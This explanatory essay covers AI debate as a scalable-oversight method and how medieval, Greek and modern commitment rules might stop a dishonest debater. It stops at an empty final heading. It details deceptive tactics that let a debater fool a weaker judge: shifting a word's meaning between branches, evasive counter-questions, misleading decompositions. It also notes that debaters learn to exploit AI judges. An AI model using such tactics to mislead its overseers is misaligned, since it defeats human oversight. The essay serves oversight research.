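# Cross-examination, commitment tracking and loss by self-contradiction in AI debate

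## How AI debate works and how a debater can shift its meaning

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Much of today's training depends on someone rating a model's output, and a rater who cannot follow the work can only rate how good it looks. In *Writeup*, their account of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying by how convincing the answers seem to a layperson, which gives the physicist an incentive to be lazy and plausible. Debate adds a second physicist, paid for showing where the first one went wrong.

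In the basic game, both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues let both debaters defend the same answer, but experiments usually assign the sides. The honest debater defends the correct answer truthfully, and the dishonest debater defends a worse one by any means the rules allow. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy, then a system trained to win debates should end up honest. After training, people can skip the debate and use the opening answer, which is what they wanted.

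AI debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge may think that settles the question. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a new fact, and the exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant to holidays, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered Bob by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice.

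Following a single line of argument is also meant to let debate settle questions far too big for the judge. The full case for an answer is a tree, in which the answer rests on sub-claims and those rest on further sub-claims. Recursion means making one disputed sub-claim the subject of the next round, until the dispute is small enough to judge. A branch is the line of debate that follows one such sub-claim and leaves the others aside. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a million, and Bob knows her total is wrong. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob identifies a wrong count, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number. This takes about twenty rounds, and the judge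 only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a more practical example, in which one system writes a change to a program and another reviews it. The judge then has to understand only a narrow claim about one piece of the code.

Beth Barnes, who led the OpenAI experiments with Paul Christiano, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that a debate transcript should not convince anyone by itself. It counts as evidence only if the losing side would have attacked any weak point it could find. The judge saves effort by not looking at most of the tree of arguments, but has to trust every claim that nobody challenged.

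Whether lies are harder to defend is an empirical question, and the results so far depend a good deal on the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to judge debates between two copies of one model on scientific topics that few of them knew. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed, and some did worse after reading a debate. On code and logic puzzles, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found gains in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which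 used debate to train models with feedback from an AI judge, states that with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

### Free-text debates at OpenAI in 2019

The OpenAI team looked for good debate rules by having people play the debaters. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but still mislead most readers. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

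At first the debaters exchanged free text in statements of up to 350 characters. This did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on a debate. The honest debater was supposed to be able to narrow the debate down to the flaw, but in practice the dishonest debater evaded them. In one exchange about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, offered a possible interpretation, and added a question of their own. Someone who was honestly puzzled might have written much the same reply, so the tactic is easy to get away with.

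Other debaters ignored questions or complained that they were too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way early on, then filled in that breakdown with individually true statements, so the honest side had to try to attack the framework instead of an error. Barnes and colleagues describe debates in which the two sides seemed to be restating their most compelling points in slightly different words.

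Barnes argued to Filan that careful reading would not be enough to solve this problem. If two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand, and each insists that the other has made a mistake, they can tell which alleged mistake to pursue, but you can't, however closely you listen. A good format should therefore let the debaters use their knowledge to decide where the debate goes, which is why the team made recursion an explicit rule.

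Under the new rules, each debater supported a position with two to four claims, all within 250 characters, and then raised objections to the other side's argument. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the only subject of the next round, which made changing the subject much less useful. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose that objection. Whoever won the last round won the debate. The judge could look back at earlier rounds for context but was meant to decide on the final one.

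Recursion left a separate problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so large that neither side can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano later named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as a major obstacle for the theory of debate, though one on which later protocols have made progress. The problem that matters here is more frustrating, because the honest debater may know exactly what is wrong and still be unable to get the judge to see it.

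### One claim with two readings

The recursive format did not stop a debater who stayed on the subject and changed what the words meant. Barnes and colleagues set out the structure with letters. The dishonest debater wants to establish a conclusion Y, and argues that X is true and that X implies Y. But X is ambiguous:

- On the reading X1, the claim is true but does not imply Y.
- On the reading X2, the claim does imply Y but is false.

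If the honest debater challenges the truth of X, the dishonest debater says that X meant X1 and successfully defends X1. If the honest debater instead challenges the step from X to Y, the dishonest debater says that X meant X2, which does support Y. Each defence holds up on its own, but no single reading of X is both true and enough to support Y, and the dishonest debater never has to offer one. Local adaptation is the general term used here for answering each challenge in the way that suits the current branch, regardless of what the debater said or would say in another.

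Barnes and colleagues compare this shift in meaning to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold position and, when attacked, claims to have meant a more modest one that is easier to defend. The two are much alike, but recursion makes the trick safer for the debater. In ordinary conversation, the same audience hears both versions and may notice the retreat. In a recursive debate, the two versions belong to different branches, only one of which takes place.

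### Five primes between 0 and 10

An example with prime numbers shows the whole manoeuvre. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To support the claim, the debater splits the range and says that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, for a total of five.

If the debate goes into the first half, the dishonest debater lists 2, 3 and 5. The judge checks that each is prime and that none is above 5, and finds nothing wrong. If the debate goes into the second half, the debater lists 5 and 7. Both are prime and neither is below 5 or above 10, so the judge again finds nothing wrong. The debater counts 5 in both halves. The judge would have to compare the two lists to notice this, but sees only one list in either branch.

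The honest debater could leave the halves alone and attack the addition. Then the dishonest debater says that of course the two ranges meet without overlapping, so that the counts for the halves must add up to the count for the whole. That is perfectly good reasoning about ranges that do not overlap. It just isn't the reading under which both counts were right. Everything depends on whether "between" includes the end points, and there are only four ways to take it:

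| Which end points "between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | Sum | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 5 | The sum counts 5 twice |
| Upper only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | 4 | The second half has one prime, not two |
| Lower only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | 4 | The first half has two primes, not three |
| Neither | 2, 3 | 7 | 3 | Both counts are too high, and 5 belongs to neither half |

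The first row is X1, where both counts are true but do not yield five. The second and third rows are versions of X2, where the two counts would yield five if both were true, but one count is false. The argument fails in every row, and the dishonest debater avoids losing by continually switching between rows.

With so few readings, the honest debater can easily reply by asking what "between" means before choosing where to attack. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge this. But when a concept takes more words to pin down than the judge has time to read, any clarification short enough for the judge to read leaves at least two readings open, and the dishonest debater can keep choosing between them.

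The physics debates soon reached that point. In one of them, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Its displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, but this doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make the water spill, but that displacement doesn't increase. The honest debater can tell the judge that the phrase meant something different in an earlier round, but the judge must then hold two parts of the argument in mind and compare them, which recursion was meant to make unnecessary. Barnes and colleagues report that this response did not work reliably, and they expected it to work less well with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

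Irving and colleagues had already measured how much this kind of freedom helps a dishonest debater, using a game without language. Two programs see a handwritten digit and take turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that sees nothing else. One program argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. With four pixels revealed in total, the honest program won 85.2% of games when the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start. The honest program won only 59.7% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest program, which could then change its false digit during play. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the dishonest program gained from not having to commit to one digit. It is unknown how far these figures carry over to arguments in English, but the direction is what the example of the primes would lead one to expect.

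### Why the judge cannot just punish ambiguity

Barnes and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of having the judge rule against any debater who makes an ambiguous claim, because honest debaters will inevitably make ambiguous claims too. They have the same 250-character limit and are often explaining ideas that are new to the judge. Recursion makes the problem worse because it takes a small claim out of the context that made it clear. Even "weight" has two reasonable meanings in the iceberg puzzle, the force pressing downwards and the mass times gravity, which differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. Under a rule against ambiguity, a dishonest opponent could win by pointing out that an honest debater's use of "weight" is ambiguous.

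The dishonest debater reveals itself by giving answers that cannot all be true together. So it seems better to punish contradiction but not vagueness, and debate has had similar rules from the start. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater who switches arguments loses. The OpenAI judges were to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so compelling evidence of a lie settled the debate. But *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a later experiment with human debaters, dropped the requirement that judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie.

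In the primes example, there may be no contradiction on the record to punish. The dishonest debater lists 2, 3 and 5 in one branch, or 5 and 7 in the other, but the debate enters only one branch, so the conflict is between what the debater said and what it would have said in the other. Older traditions of disputation bound a disputant to earlier answers, and the OpenAI team's own remedy was to question a copy of the debater that does not know which branch came next. Both are ways to get the second answer, or something that commits the debater to it, on the record. A self-contradiction rule, under which a debater shown to have contradicted itself loses the debate, can then apply. Can such a rule stop a debater who fits every answer to its branch, without also defeating honest debaters who merely word something badly?

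## How disputation rules make earlier answers binding

Medieval logicians used a form of disputation to test whether a speaker could avoid contradicting himself. They called it an *obligatio*, or obligation, because one of the two participants accepted certain duties for as long as the exchange lasted. It grew out of the question-and-answer contests that Aristotle described, and became part of the logic that undergraduates learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* explains that nobody held one of these disputations to find out whether something was true. According to *Obligationes* (Dutilh Novaes and Uckelman, 2016), the statement the respondent had to accept was typically false.

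### Defending a falsehood until time is up

The form that medieval authors discussed most was *positio*, or positing. An opponent puts forward an opening statement, the *positum*, to a respondent, who can refuse it and should do so if it contradicts itself. If the respondent admits it, he must concede it whenever the opponent proposes it, and he takes on any further duties that follow from this one. The opponent then puts forward more statements, the *proposita*, one at a time, and the respondent answers each with "I concede it", "I deny it" or "I doubt it". Doubting a statement means declining to take a side, so it commits him to nothing.

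The opponent ends the exchange by saying "Cedat tempus", or "time is up". He can also use the phrase to stop the clock while he points out a mistake. The respondent's duties hold only while the clock is running, so he can concede something absurd without anyone assuming he believes it. *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance* (Dutilh Novaes, 2005) treats the exchange as a game that the respondent wins by staying consistent for the agreed time and loses if he concedes a contradictory set of statements.

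Historians disagree about the purpose of these disputations. Some think they trained or examined students, while others see them as a theory of counterfactual reasoning or an ancestor of the thesis defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading a finished idea of consistency back into the earliest disputations. Logicians of the early thirteenth century had no standard concept of a set of statements that can all be true together, and these disputations helped them develop one. This makes it less surprising that two of the best-known sets of rules disagree about what a consistent respondent has to do.

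### Burley's rule: answer to the whole record

Walter Burley wrote the standard treatment at Oxford in about 1302. Under his rules, the respondent's record consists of the positum, everything he has conceded, and the negation of everything he has denied. He must concede any propositum that follows from this record and deny any whose negation follows. If neither the propositum nor its negation follows, the propositum is "irrelevant", and he concedes it if he knows it is true, denies it if he knows it is false, and otherwise doubts it.

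The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the positum that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. The opponent proposes that Atlanta is south of the Mason-Dixon Line, which is the southern border of Pennsylvania. The positum implies neither this nor its negation, and the respondent knows it is true, so he concedes it. The opponent then proposes that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the Mason-Dixon Line. This is false, but the respondent must concede it because it follows from the positum and his earlier concession.

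Suppose the opponent reverses the order and asks first whether the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line. The positum alone does not settle this, and the respondent knows that the real capital is to the north, so he denies it. When the opponent then asks about Atlanta, the respondent is already committed to saying that Atlanta is the capital and that the capital is not south of the line. He must therefore deny that Atlanta is south of the line, although this is true and he would have conceded it if asked about Atlanta first. Both pairs of answers are consistent with the same false positum, and the opponent determines which pair the respondent gives by choosing which question to ask first.

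Uckelman, in *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems*, turns Burley's rules into a formal procedure that shows why this works. The respondent's commitment set grows with each reply:

C(n) = C(n − 1) ∪ {r(n)}

Here r(n) is the statement the respondent has just conceded, or the negation of the one he has just denied. Doubting a statement adds nothing of substance to his set. The opponent's set stays empty because he proposes statements without vouching for them.

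We can also picture this process as ruling out possible situations. Conceding a statement removes every situation in which it is false, and denying it removes every situation in which it is true. A statement follows from the record when it is true in all the remaining situations, and the respondent has lost when none remain. The positum about Atlanta leaves two kinds of situation, one in which Atlanta and the capital are both south of the line and one in which neither is. The answer to the first question removes one kind, and the answer to the second only confirms the other.

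A respondent who keeps to Burley's rules can therefore never lose, provided that the positum was possible to begin with. Conceding a statement that follows from the record rules out none of the remaining situations. An irrelevant statement is true in some of those situations and false in others, so either answer leaves some of them possible. However many questions the opponent asks, there is always a consistent reply, even though the respondent is defending something false. He may find it hard to work out that reply.

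The respondent may still have to change a reply. Suppose the positum is that either the pope is sitting or Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. The opponent first proposes that the pope is sitting. The respondent doesn't know, so he doubts it. The opponent then proposes that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania, which the respondent denies. If the opponent proposes again that the pope is sitting, the respondent must concede it, because it follows from the positum and his denial, even though he has learned nothing new about the pope. Uckelman observes that a respondent who follows the rules only ever changes a reply from doubt to a concession or a denial. Under Burley's rules, a respondent who moves from "I concede it" to "I deny it" has therefore made a mistake somewhere.

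### Swyneshed's rule: answer to the positum alone

Roger Swyneshed, who wrote his treatise between 1330 and 1335, kept most of these rules but changed the definition of relevance. He counted a propositum as relevant only if it or its negation follows from the positum alone, so the respondent can ignore every answer he has given since accepting the positum.

*Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages* (Uckelman, 2012) reports that Swyneshed disliked two results of the older approach. A respondent could have to give different answers to the same question, and an opponent could make a respondent who had accepted a false positum concede almost anything. To see how the second happens, call the positum p, and let q be any statement consistent with p. The opponent first proposes "not-p or q". The respondent has to concede it because p is false, which makes the whole statement true. (If p implies q, he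 has to concede it anyway, because it follows from p.) But p and "not-p or q" together imply q, so he also has to concede q when the opponent proposes it next.

In the Atlanta example, the opponent can first propose that either Atlanta is not the capital of Pennsylvania or the pope is in Atlanta, and then propose that the pope is in Atlanta. Burley's respondent concedes both. Swyneshed's respondent concedes the first but answers the second from his own knowledge, because the positum alone implies nothing about where the pope is. Richard Kilvington had used another rule in about 1325. On one reading of his text, the respondent answers an irrelevant propositum according to whether it would be true if the positum were true. This also stops the opponent from forcing the second concession, because if Atlanta were the capital, the first proposal would be true only if the pope really were there.

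Swyneshed's own example shows that, under his change, you can follow the rules perfectly and still concede statements that cannot all be true. You know that you are sitting somewhere in Oxford, and the opponent posits that you are in Rome or you are running. When he proposes this same statement, you concede it. He then proposes that you are not in Rome. The positum does not settle this either way, and it is true, so you concede it. He proposes that you are not running, and you concede that for the same reason. Your last two concessions together contradict the first.

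Swyneshed accepted this openly. Several later logicians did not, among them Ralph Strode, who rejected parts of the theory heatedly. Robert Eland reported both approaches and told the respondent to pick whichever he liked. For a possible positum, the two rules give these guarantees:

| The respondent never has to... | Burley | Swyneshed |
|---|---|---|
| concede an impossible statement | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
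| concede a statement and also its negation | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| concede statements that cannot all be true together | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| give different replies to the same propositum | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |

Uckelman is less troubled by the inconsistency than some readers have been. The answers that follow from the positum are consistent with one another, as are those that come from the respondent's knowledge, and only a mixture of the two can be inconsistent. She objects more that, if earlier replies make no difference, the opponent could write down all his statements at the start and hand over the list. Swyneshed's opponent is therefore more like someone who hands out a written test, whereas Burley's is like an oral examiner who takes account of what the student has just said.

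### Commitment stores

The philosopher Charles Hamblin cited the obligatio as an inspiration for the formal dialogue systems he proposed in *Fallacies* (1970). He gave each participant a commitment store, a running record of the statements they can be held to, with rules for adding and removing statements. Walton (2011) sets out the best known of these systems in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*. By Hamblin's definition, you are committed to a statement, whether or not you believe it, if you make it, if you agree to it when someone else makes it, or if it clearly follows from other statements you have made or agreed to.

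Participants in Hamblin's system can make statements, ask questions and withdraw a statement by saying "No commitment A". They can also ask "Why A?". The other participant must then repeat A, withdraw it, or offer a reason B together with "if B then A". The last option gives the questioner two more statements to use. The system has no automatic penalty for contradiction. A participant can stay committed to both A and not-A until the other says "Resolve A", and must then withdraw one of the two.

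Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, illustrates this with someone who claims never to answer questions. The questioner asks whether that was an answer to a question, and the respondent's store then changes as follows:

| What the respondent does | The respondent's store afterwards |
|---|---|
| Claims never to answer a question | "I never answer a question" |
| Agrees that this was an answer to a question | "I never answer a question"; "that was my answer to your question" |
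| Agrees to what follows from this | "I never answer a question"; "that was my answer to your question"; "I did answer a question" |
| On hearing that these conflict, replies "Well, sometimes" | "That was my answer to your question"; "I did answer a question"; "I sometimes answer questions" |

The contradiction exists after the second step, since Hamblin's definition covers whatever clearly follows from a statement. The third step makes it too obvious for the respondent to dismiss. Krabbe counts this as a loss for the respondent, but the loss comes from having to withdraw the claim they set out to defend. If the conflict had been between two side remarks, the respondent could have withdrawn one and continued.

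Jim Mackenzie's system DC, which he published in 1979 to study question-begging, has stricter rules about when a participant may demand a resolution. *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"* (Yuan, Moore and Grierson, 2003) describes a version that David Moore had amended. A participant can demand a resolution if the other's store contains an immediate inconsistency, or if the other withdraws or challenges something that follows immediately from that store. Someone who has accepted A and "if A then B" must therefore either accept B or give up one of those two statements. Because the rules cover only immediate inconsistencies and consequences, a participant who sees a contradiction several steps away has to ask the questions that expose it.

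In DC, a record can also be wrong about what someone accepts, because any statement goes into both participants' stores, as if the listener had agreed to it. Yuan and colleagues built two programs, Simon and Chris, and had them debate capital punishment by choosing moves at random. At one point Simon states that capital punishment is acceptable, and this goes into Chris's store too. When Chris then states that it is not acceptable, Simon demands that Chris resolve the contradiction, although Chris has never agreed with Simon. Yuan and colleagues call this a form of the straw man fallacy.

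In four such debates, they judged 19 of the 258 moves that DC permitted to be fallacious and 24 of the automatic referee's 35 rulings to be inappropriate. In one ruling, the referee did not let Chris answer a direct question because the answer was already in both stores. Programs that move at random will reach odd situations more often than people would, so these are not error rates for ordinary debates. Still, most of the referee's rulings were bad even though the programs used a fixed list of unambiguous statements.

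### Taking a statement back

Medieval respondents could not withdraw a concession before the disputation ended, whereas Hamblin's participants can withdraw almost anything at any time, which makes it hard to build an argument on what they say. Krabbe gives the example of someone who agrees that a witness is trustworthy, is told that they must therefore accept his statement, and replies that perhaps he is not really trustworthy. But some withdrawal is necessary, because a disagreement can be resolved only if one side gives up its claim or the other gives up its doubt.

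Krabbe's answer draws on the rules he worked out with Douglas Walton in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They allow many withdrawals, with consequences that depend on the kind of commitment. An assertion is a statement you have to defend if challenged. You may withdraw an assertion without explaining why, but you must also withdraw the reasons that depended on it. In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter argues that the good skating weather will last because, according to John, the almanac says so. When Olga asks what good the almanac is, Peter gives it up and points to the weather reports instead. He also has to withdraw John's report, which was only useful if the almanac could be trusted. If Peter gives up his original claim about the weather, he loses the discussion.

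A mere concession is a statement that you let the other side use without having to defend it. You can withdraw some concessions freely, at least in an informal discussion. You have to give a reason for withdrawing others, which Krabbe calls presumptions, and there are some you cannot withdraw without ending the discussion. If you have accepted every premise of an argument, you can reject its conclusion only by withdrawing a premise, which may be one your own argument needed.

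You might also refuse to accept a point that I think follows from what you have already said. Under Walton and Krabbe's rules, I can demand that we settle this in a separate, stricter dialogue, where the only withdrawal allowed is the one that ends it. If I win, you have to accept the point when we return to the main discussion. You can withdraw it later only if you also withdraw one of the earlier statements I used to win.

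Participants can also have commitments that nobody has stated, which Krabbe calls "dark-side" commitments. People have to infer these from a participant's background and behaviour, including what the participant has said outside the present discussion. For example, when Olga questions whether the almanac is any good, Peter reminds her that she has always trusted it completely, and she admits it. Krabbe suggests that once someone has revealed such a commitment, the participant who holds it should not be able to withdraw it for the rest of that discussion.

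### Which contradictions should lose an AI debate?

These writers were not designing rules for AI debate, and the comparison that follows is not theirs. Much like a medieval respondent, a dishonest debater has to defend a false positum for a limited time while someone else asks the questions. An honest debater's positum is true, and under either medieval rule, a respondent who accepts a true positum, knows the facts and words them clearly cannot be forced into a contradiction, because true statements never contradict one another.

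A debater that the judge holds to the whole transcript resembles Burley's respondent. It can't adapt as easily to the current branch, because each answer must also fit what it said before. By Burley's rules, though, a dishonest debater whose false answer could have been true always has a reply that keeps the transcript consistent. A judge who punishes only contradiction will never catch such a debater if it is skilful enough to find those replies.

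To stay consistent, a dishonest debater still has to accept more and more falsehoods to protect the first one. An honest debater can try to steer its opponent towards a falsehood that the judge can check, such as the claim that Atlanta is not south of the Mason-Dixon Line. The "not-p or q" shortcut will not do this reliably. It worked on Burley's respondent because he had to concede any irrelevant statement that he knew to be true, but a dishonest debater has no such duty and can deny "not-p or q".

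Mathematical claims differ from claims about Pennsylvania, because a false one could not have been true. On any fixed reading of "between", there is no consistent account in which there are five primes between 0 and 10. Even so, the contradiction comes out only when enough answers are on record. In the example of the primes, the dishonest debater needs three statements, and gives each of them in a different branch:

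- 5 lies between 0 and 5.
- 5 lies between 5 and 10.
- No number lies in both ranges.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. They have the same structure as Swyneshed's three statements about Rome and running.

A copy of the debater that answers from the starting position alone resembles Swyneshed's respondent. It has the answer it must defend and its other knowledge, but no record of the replies given since, so the order of later questions cannot affect its answers. It may well accept all three statements about the primes if each comes up separately. Swyneshed treated this as correct play, but in AI debate it is exactly what the honest debater hopes to show the judge. Unlike Swyneshed's respondent, the copy does not have to answer truthfully when a question is irrelevant to its claim. Two copies may also answer the same question differently, because language models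 usually generate text with some randomness.

A self-contradiction rule therefore has to define what counts as a contradiction. If it forbids only asserting both a statement and its exact negation, the debater in the primes example never breaks it. A rule that required the same answer to the same question every time would be stricter, but it would wrongly punish anyone who first doubted a claim and later accepted it. Burley's respondent may have to do this, and an honest debater may do it after hearing a good argument.

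The primes example calls for a rule against statements that cannot all be true together. Twenty recorded statements contain 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, too many for a weak judge to check, so the opponent would have to point out the inconsistent ones. Adopting Mackenzie's restriction to immediate inconsistencies would help, because the judge would then have only a short step to check. A debater would not be penalized for a more distant contradiction until the opponent had drawn out the steps in between.

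All this assumes that the words keep their meaning. A commitment store contains sentences, and a debater can always claim to have used the same sentence in another sense. The dishonest debater could say that "between" included the end points in one answer but not in another, and then its three statements about the primes would not conflict. Uckelman notes a similar limit in Burley's rules, under which a respondent who has accepted that Marcus is Roman does not have to concede that Tullius is Roman unless it is already clear that Marcus is Tullius.

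A few medieval logicians, including William of Ockham, allowed the respondent a fourth reply, drawing a distinction when the opponent's statement was ambiguous. A separate kind of obligatio, *institutio*, concerned the meaning of a word instead of the truth of a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of agreeing to call a tail a leg and then asking how many legs a lion has. The answer could be five or four. The two sides in an AI debate could likewise fix the meaning of "between" at the start, but, as Barnes and colleagues pointed out, this works only for concepts that take few words to define.

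Krabbe's unstated commitments are the closest equivalent to what a debater would have said in another branch, which a recursive debate leaves out. Peter can hold Olga to her trust in the almanac because she honestly admits it. A dishonest debater would deny having held the other view, so the honest debater needs to quote an answer that its opponent actually gave.

The rules on withdrawal also suggest a milder penalty than automatic loss. A debater shown to have contradicted itself would have to withdraw one of the conflicting statements and everything that depended on it. If the dishonest debater withdrew "5 lies between 5 and 10", it would also lose its count of two primes in that range, and its argument for a total of five would fail. An honest debater who had worded a side remark badly would lose only the remark. But a debater can offer a new argument after withdrawing an old one, as Peter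 did when he replaced the almanac with the weather reports, so a dishonest debater could keep replacing one bad argument with another for as long as the rules allowed.

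## When a contradiction counts as defeat in Greek and Indian debate

In classical Indian debate, a speaker who changed his argument after hearing an objection could lose for changing it, even if the new argument was better. The Greek rule was narrower. A speaker lost when a questioner used his answers to derive the opposite of his claim. Under either rule, a fault ends a debate only if somebody points it out, and people who want to win will also point out faults that are not there.

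### Refutation from the answerer's own words

In the Greek exchange, the answerer defends a thesis and the questioner asks him yes-or-no questions. The questioner tries to collect answers that together imply the contradictory of the thesis. He may use only what the answerer has granted, and if that is not enough, the thesis stands.

Socrates argues in this way in Plato's dialogues. In the *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro says that an act is pious if the gods love it and impious if they do not. He also believes that the gods quarrel about what is right, so some love acts that others hate. Socrates points out that the same acts must then be both pious and impious, although Euthyphro has agreed that these are opposites.

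Aristotle, in *On Sophistical Refutations*, sets out the conditions that an argument of this kind has to meet:

- It must deny the very thing that the answerer asserted, and not just something with the same name.
- It must deny it in the same respect, relation and manner, and at the same time.
- The denial must follow necessarily from what the answerer granted.
- The questioner must not assume the point he is trying to prove.

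If any of these is missing, the refutation is only apparent. Two is double one but not double three, so someone could say it is both double and not double. A shape can be twice as long as another but not twice as broad, or twice its size today but not tomorrow. These cases would fool nobody, but people often grant a statement without its qualification because the difference seems too small to matter. For example, when asked whether something half white and half black is white or black, they tend to think they must say both or neither.

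One god can love an act that another hates without contradiction, just as two is double one but not double three. Euthyphro contradicts himself because his definition of the pious doesn't say which gods must love the act. When Socrates suggests that the pious is what all the gods love, Euthyphro accepts the change, which removes this contradiction.

Ambiguous words produce apparent refutations too. "The sick man is healthy" sounds like a contradiction, but it may only mean that the man who was sick has recovered. Even when two words have the same meaning, the questioner has to establish this. If the thesis was about a doublet and he reaches a conclusion about a cloak, Aristotle wants him to ask a further question to show that the words are synonyms.

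An honest debater could ask the same further question in the example of the primes. Once the dishonest debater's three statements about 5 and the two ranges are on record, the honest debater asks whether "between" meant the same thing each time. If the dishonest debater says yes, its statements contradict one another by Aristotle's standard. If it says no, it has admitted that its counts and its addition depend on different readings, and its argument for five primes fails. With a harder concept, the judge may be unable to check the answer.

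Aristotle warns that no answerer could escape refutation if an argument that depends on an ambiguity counted as one. Barnes and colleagues gave much the same reason for not letting judges rule against a debater for making an ambiguous claim.

Aristotle leaves it mostly to the answerer to notice ambiguities. He thinks it would be absurd to make the questioner list the senses of his words, because the questioner may not know that they have more than one. An answerer who sees two meanings should say so before he answers. If he raises the distinction only after the contradiction has come out, he can't show that he had it in mind from the start. This is hard on people who know their subject but are not used to debating it. Aristotle observes that laymen regularly trap experts with bad arguments because the experts cannot draw the necessary distinction. The experts either say yes to the wrong question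 or leave the audience thinking that they did.

### What a refutation proves

Suppose an answerer defends a thesis T and concedes A and B, which together imply not-T. At least one of the three must be false, but the argument does not establish which. If T is true, the answerer's mistake was to concede A or B. Euthyphro, for example, could have kept his definition and given up his belief that the gods quarrel. Readers of Plato have long argued about why Socrates usually treats the thesis as the claim to give up.

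Aristotle's partial test is to remove the thesis and see whether the contradiction still follows. In his example, a questioner wants to prove that the soul and life are different. The questioner says that coming to be is the contrary of perishing, and that death, a kind of perishing, is the contrary of life. The questioner concludes that life must be a kind of coming to be, which is impossible, so the soul and life are different. But the impossible result follows from the premises about life and death alone, so it has no bearing on whether the soul and life are the same.

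In the primes example, the three statements about "between" conflict whether or not there are five primes between 0 and 10, so by Aristotle's test they do not refute the claim that there are five. They do show that the dishonest debater's argument for that claim is unsound, because the argument depends on all three statements. If the dishonest debater has no other argument, the judge has good reason to prefer the honest debater's answer. A contradiction between two side remarks would give the judge much less reason to prefer either answer.

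In *Topics*, his handbook for these debates, Aristotle distinguishes taking up a wrong position from defending a position badly. The questioner should make the answerer say the most absurd things that follow from his thesis, and the answerer should make it clear that they result from the thesis and not from how he defended it. An answerer can therefore answer well even if his thesis is hopeless and is refuted. Aristotle also advises answerers to try attacking a thesis themselves before agreeing to defend it.

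An answerer can also spoil the argument by conceding what he should have refused. Aristotle remarks that people often contradict themselves even when nobody is questioning them, so under questioning they agree to one statement and then to its contrary. He blames the answerer, not the questioner, for the bad argument that results.

The opposite fault is to refuse what one should concede. Aristotle considers an answerer ill-tempered if he has accepted many instances of a general claim and knows of no exception, but still refuses the claim itself. Having a clever argument against the claim does not always excuse the refusal. Zeno's argument that nothing can move, for example, is hard to answer, but that is no reason to stop saying that things move.

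Questioners can fail too, even with a cooperative answerer. Aristotle lists five criticisms of an argument considered by itself:

1. No conclusion follows from the answers.
2. A conclusion follows, but it has nothing to do with the thesis.
3. The argument needs extra premises that are weaker than the ones the questioner asked for.
4. Some of the premises are unnecessary.
5. The premises are less credible than the conclusion, or harder to prove.

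*Begging the Question as a Criticism of an Argument in Itself* treats these as successive filters, so a sham refutation that passes one may still fail the next. The fifth matters most in deciding what to give up. If the answerer's concessions are harder to believe than the conclusion drawn from them, the argument gives nobody a new reason to reject the thesis.

Aristotle thinks both sides in a debate share a task, and that anyone who obstructs it is a bad partner. He compares contentious arguers to runners who commit fouls because they are determined to win by any means. His remedy is mostly training, since someone who knows the definition of a refutation can say which of its conditions a sham refutation fails to meet. Indian debaters had stronger protection, because an accuser could lose the debate by making a false accusation.

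### The Nyāya grounds of defeat

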